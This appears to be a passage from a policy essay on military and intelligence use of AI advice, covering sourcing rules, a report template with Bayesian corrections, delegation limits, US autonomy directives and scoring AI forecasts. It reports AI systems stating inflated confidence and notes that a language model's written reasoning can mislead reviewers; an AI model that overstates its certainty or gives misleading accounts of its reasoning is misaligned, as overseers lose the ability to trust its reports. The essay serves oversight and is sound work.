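Sourcing rules have changed more. In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a new standard on citing open-source material. MeriTalk reports that it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and AI services, including generative models. The 2017 version didn't mention AI, according to Pangea Research. An ODNI official told GovCIO Media & Research that the new standard was the first of several updates (*IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*).

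It isn't clear that these rules applied to the ship report, which mixed open sources with classified intercepts. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the results. Still, if the report had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, every reader would have known from the start what officials discovered only just before the operation.

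A citation doesn't show how often the system is right, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute. A reader may take "90% confidence" for an analyst's confidence in the evidence, when it is only an untested claim about likelihood. Livingstone recalls an experimental US Air Force targeting system that reported 90% confidence in 2021 but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. The general who described it said it had been trained on the wrong data.

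Analysts can use the directive's two categories for AI advice if they base both on test results. The probability, corrected for the system's record and the base rate, belongs under likelihood, while confidence should reflect the number of test cases and how closely they resemble the present one. If the Air Force system labelled an object a missile launcher, an analyst who knew its record would start from about 25%, or "unlikely", and would be more confident in that figure the more thorough the tests had been.

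### A template for passing on machine advice

A report on machine advice needs only a few lines beyond the finding. The version below shows how the ship report could have looked. Its probabilities are invented, its dates are blank because CNN did not publish them, and it assumes the analyst had made no checks.

| Line | Ship report |
|---|---|
| Finding | A Chinese ship may be carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. |
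| Source | A chatbot identified the cargo from manifest data, open sources and signals intelligence. AI also formatted this report. |
| Age of data | Manifest: [date]. Intercepts: [dates]. |
| Stated probability | 95%, from the chatbot |
| Corrected probability | 4% to 31% |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low: one AI identification, with no independent support |
| Checked so far | Nothing. No specialist has seen the manifest entry. |
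| What would change this view | If a specialist recognises ordinary industrial goods, withdraw the report. If independent evidence points to the same cargo, raise the probability. |

The corrected range comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose tests showed that the chatbot flags 90% of manifests that contain such components and 2% of those that don't. A flag then multiplies the odds that a ship carries them by 45. If one comparable ship in 1,000 carries them, the probability after the flag is 4%. If one in 100 does, perhaps because other intelligence had already narrowed the search, the probability is 31%.

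A specialist's opinion would help but might not be enough to justify boarding. Suppose specialists recognise 90% of real components, mistake 5% of innocent cargoes for components, and make different mistakes from the chatbot. A specialist who agreed with the chatbot would raise the 4% to 45% and the 31% to 89%. Both are still below the 91% needed to justify boarding if a wrong boarding does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Wrongly boarding a Chinese ship could do much more harm than that. The commander would do better to have the ship followed and look for more evidence.

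The template is useful only if the next summary includes it. Each office should copy the lines unchanged and add its own checks below, with a name and a time. It should keep both the stated and the corrected probability, so that nobody applies the same correction twice. Two reports based on the same chatbot answer should share a reference number, or a commander may count them as two sources. With some exceptions, ODNI's *ICD 206* already requires sourcing information in every distributed version of the reports it covers, so this would extend an existing practice.

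A report should include the source and the doubt even when there is time for only one sentence: "Chatbot output indicates that this ship has nuclear components, but nobody has checked, and it is probably wrong."

Analysts may misuse the template by marking every report "low confidence" to protect themselves. Readers will then stop noticing the phrase and could miss a true warning. The template's last line gives some protection against this, because it must name a check that somebody can carry out. The analyst who noticed the changes in Minab in 2019 had a doubt that a new look at the building could have settled. A field for open doubts in the target record would have shown it to the people who chose the targets.

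## Setting limits on delegation and scoring the advice afterwards

A clear report helps a commander weigh advice that a system has already given. An organisation can avoid some errors sooner, by deciding before a crisis which questions staff may put to a system and what they may do with its answers. Four tests cover most of what matters:

1. Can someone check the answer before the decision is due?
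2. Can the organisation undo the action if the answer turns out to be wrong?
3. How close is the case to the conditions in which testers have tried the system?
4. How good is the human alternative?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the first two in a longer list of features that should determine how closely people supervise a task. They argue that if a result is hard to verify, whoever does the work must either have earned a lot of trust or get expensive oversight. For high-stakes work, the cost of that oversight can make it cheaper to give the task to a person than to an AI.

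The first test depends on staff numbers as well as methods. If a proper check takes two hours, the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign would have needed 2,000 hours of checking, or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same worry from a hearing in Washington in September.

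The table applies the tests to three tasks.

| | Translating intercepts | Forecasting a flood | Judging an adversary's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in time? | Usually. A linguist can recheck a key passage in minutes. | Partly. River gauges show whether the forecast is on track. | Rarely. The truth may emerge only when the adversary acts. |
| Undo the action? | Yes, until someone acts on the translation | Evacuation, mostly. Failing to evacuate, no. | Often not, if the response is a strike |
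| Close to tested conditions? | Yes for common languages, less so for dialect and code words | Yes for ordinary floods, no for record ones | No. Precedents are few and differ from one another. |
| Human alternative | Accurate, but far too slow to cover everything | Good: forecasters with physics-based models | Weak. Experts often disagree. |
| Sensible limit | Translate everything, and have a linguist check any passage that a decision depends on | Combine the forecast with others, and apply a threshold set in advance | Use it to suggest explanations and evidence to look for |

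Machine translation deserves the widest use because most intercepts would otherwise go unread. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 a day and its linguists can read 500. Software that translates them all, and gets 5% badly wrong, lets the linguists choose their 500 from rough translations instead of choosing without knowing the contents. The worst errors make an important message look dull, since no linguist will then see it. The linguists should therefore spend part of their time on a random sample.

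Judging intent is different because, as CSET points out, forecasts about people lack the accurate models and direct observations that support forecasts based on physical laws. Poor human judgement justifies using a system only if someone can show that the system is better. The best forecasting bots now match professionals on well-defined questions, so their estimates are worth having, but nobody has shown that they do as well at predicting what a particular leader will do in a crisis.

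The tests can also conflict. A missile-defence crew has no time to check a warning and can't call back an interceptor, but a slower human procedure might not stop the missile. Doing nothing is irreversible too, so armies delegate anyway, and safety then depends mainly on the third test. In 2003, Patriot crews had rules suited to incoming ballistic missiles, but friendly aircraft were flying in the same sky. When there is more time, a stricter rule makes sense. If nobody can check the answer or undo the action, the answer can guide the search for evidence but should not justify the action.

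*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, recommends keeping a register of delegated tasks that lists the system's level of autonomy, the reason for that level and the system's track record. Organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more, so under the framework, moving a system back to a lower level is a routine decision that carries no stigma.

### Rules for systems that only give advice

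The main US policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, not software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. They blame this gap on a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person makes the final choice. Even for weapons, the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a CNN report carried by KTVZ notes that "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

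Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to advice. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and the military would keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning. Naming a person would take almost no effort. Reviewing every target would be a safeguard, but it would also put a force at a military disadvantage by limiting how many targets it could strike in a day. Reviewers would need to treat the reasoning records with caution, because a language model's written reasons can be misleading.

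Most of CSET's proposals are steps a military unit could take itself. Commanders would decide when, where and in what context a unit may use a system, and adjust the system's settings as their tolerance for risk changes. The unit would need regular recertification, and a "responsible AI officer" would document failures and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. These measures would work even if the directive never changed, but they depend on commanders limiting a tool they may be under pressure to use.

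Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, want to widen the directive for a different reason. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that software directing a group of drones is as much a weapon as the drones are. Their definition covers any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read strictly, it would still leave out a system that only recommends a target, the gap that concerns Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

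The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require systems to record how they selected targets. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and passage was uncertain when Liang wrote.

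New rules may change little unless someone enforces them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's existing guidelines closely. The Senate bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

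Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. President Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). The Senate bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

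These commitments leave the final decision to people, but people already had that control in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when the danger came from false warnings. US guidance issued in 2024 covered warnings too, because it required a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum that the guidance accompanied, along with "associated guidance".

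### Is slow adoption the greater risk?

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, told its staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what its operators intend. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, listed testing and certification among the areas in which to remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a similar plan in July. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's plan repeats the comparison almost word for word.

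The best argument for adopting AI quickly is that people are slow and make mistakes too, and a force that waits for a better system keeps making those mistakes in the meantime. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* cites a CSET case study in which an Army corps used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, with 2,000 fewer people.

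Waiting also delays learning, and a system that nobody uses never builds up a record that could justify trusting it. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) summarizes the strategy's premise as the belief that the side which learns and fields fastest will win. Bondar and Mande add that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine.

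Those who urge caution can still object that speed does not guarantee learning. A force learns from a strike only if someone finds out whether the system identified the target correctly. The Navy's main measure of progress, "Mean Time to Effect", measures the time from capturing new data to a military response, and it improves just as much if the response is wrong. A force also can't learn from some mistakes, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war, because it gets no second attempt. Admiral Frank Bradley heads US Special Operations Command, whose analyst produced the faulty report on the Chinese ship. He told a conference that people must be confident AI will direct violence only where they intend.

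Hegseth's strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and the balance between them probably differs between tasks. Moving fast makes sense where staff can check results and reverse mistakes, as with most translation and planning. It is much harder to defend for target lists and attack warnings. Still, the two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Bondar and Mande want experiments in training and exercises, then systematic analysis of where the system fails. An agency can also run a new system alongside its staff in real operations without acting on the advice. It could start within days of buying the system and still wait months before letting it influence an irreversible decision.

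### Logging advice and scoring it

Memories of advice change once people know how events turned out, so the agency has to log it beforehand. A useful entry contains:

- the question, the prompt, the model version and the age of the data
- the stated probability and the corrected one
- the answer staff gave before they saw the advice
- the decision and the reason for it
- what outcome will count as right, and by what date

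The log must include advice the agency rejected, or nobody will learn what harm the rejections caused. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Such a board could find causes, but to estimate how often the system fails, it would also need to review a random sample of the cases that seemed to go well.

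The agency then scores the system and its staff on the same cases, using the calibration measures from earlier tests. Otherwise, if staff consult the system only on hard questions, its raw accuracy will look worse than theirs even if it is better. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the system is right 82 times and the staff 78. They disagreed on 20 questions, of which the system got 12 right and the staff 8. If both were equally good, the system would still get at least 12 of those 20 right about a quarter of the time by chance, so this lead does not justify delegating more.

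Counting near misses as well as the errors that get through provides evidence much faster. If checks catch nine out of ten serious errors, counting both gives ten times as much data. The agency should also record how late it caught each near miss. The checks are probably working if a colleague at the next desk notices the error, and probably came close to failing if officials notice it only when aircraft are already in the air. A low count of near misses can also mean that analysts are afraid to report their mistakes.

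### Why the record can mislead

Acting on a warning can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a system gives 20 warnings of attack, and an attack is really planned in ten of those cases. The agency reinforces its defences each time, which deters eight of the ten planned attacks. Only two attacks happen, so the system seems to have been wrong 18 times. A much worse system, with only two correct warnings, would leave the same record if the reinforcements deterred nobody. Reinforcements can also alarm an adversary into an attack it had not planned, which makes a wrong warning seem correct.

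One remedy is to score predictions that the response can't affect. Evacuating a town doesn't change the river's height, so a flood agency can still compare its forecast with the gauge reading. An intelligence agency can score claims about what was already true when it gave the warning, such as whether missiles had left their depot. It can also ask for separate probabilities of attack with and without reinforcements, then score the one for the choice that was made. Warnings just below the threshold for action are also useful, because they let an agency see what happens when nobody responds.

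Rare events are a separate problem because forecasts of them take a long time to score. Suppose one system puts the risk of attack at 1% a year and another at 10%. Ten years without an attack would occur 90% of the time if the first is right and 35% if the second is, so they would favour the first system by only 2.6 to 1. Scoring forecasts of more frequent events, such as border incidents, gives quicker results, but a system that predicts incidents well may still predict wars badly.

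Updates then make much of the record out of date. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. If an agency scores ten cases a week and a new version arrives every 13 weeks, it will score at most 130 cases for each version. Even if a version made no errors in those cases, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 2.3%.

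The agency can recover some of the lost evidence by keeping a private set of past cases and running both versions on them. If their answers differ on 12 cases out of 500, staff need to examine only those 12 to see whether accuracy on the set has risen or fallen. A hospital could have used a check like this to spot the riskier cancer-care advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview before upgrading to it.

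### How far one failure should lower trust

Laplace's rule gives a simple estimate of the failure rate by adding one failure and two cases to the record, then dividing failures by cases. In the second row of the table, a vendor has just updated a well-tested system, and the agency counts each old case as a tenth of a new one. That fraction is a judgement and should depend on how similarly the two versions behave.

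| System | Record | Estimated failure rate | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 20 failures in 1,000 cases | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Well tested, then updated | counts as 2 in 100 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| New | 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 15.4% |

One failure barely changes the estimate for the well-tested system but nearly doubles it for the new one. Tomašev and colleagues note that people often withdraw trust from automation quickly after an unexpected error, which would usually be an overreaction for a well-tested system. If staff made the same mistake on the same case, the failure is also no reason to prefer them to the system.

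This calculation assumes conditions have stayed the same. In a crisis, a failure may be the first sign that they haven't. Suppose the well-tested system normally fails 2% of the time but fails half the time in conditions it can't handle. On a routine day, the chance of such conditions might be 0.1%, and one failure would raise the chance that the next answer is wrong from 2.0% to 3.2%. In a crisis, with a 10% chance of such conditions, one failure would raise the chance of a wrong next answer from 7% to 37%.

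After one unexplained failure in a crisis, an agency should therefore stop using even a well-tested system for irreversible decisions while staff check its next few answers by hand. In this example, the failure raises the chance from 10% to 74% that the system can't handle the conditions, and five right answers in a row lower it to 9%. Those answers have to come from separate cases in the same crisis, because routine cases would not show whether the system can handle the new conditions.
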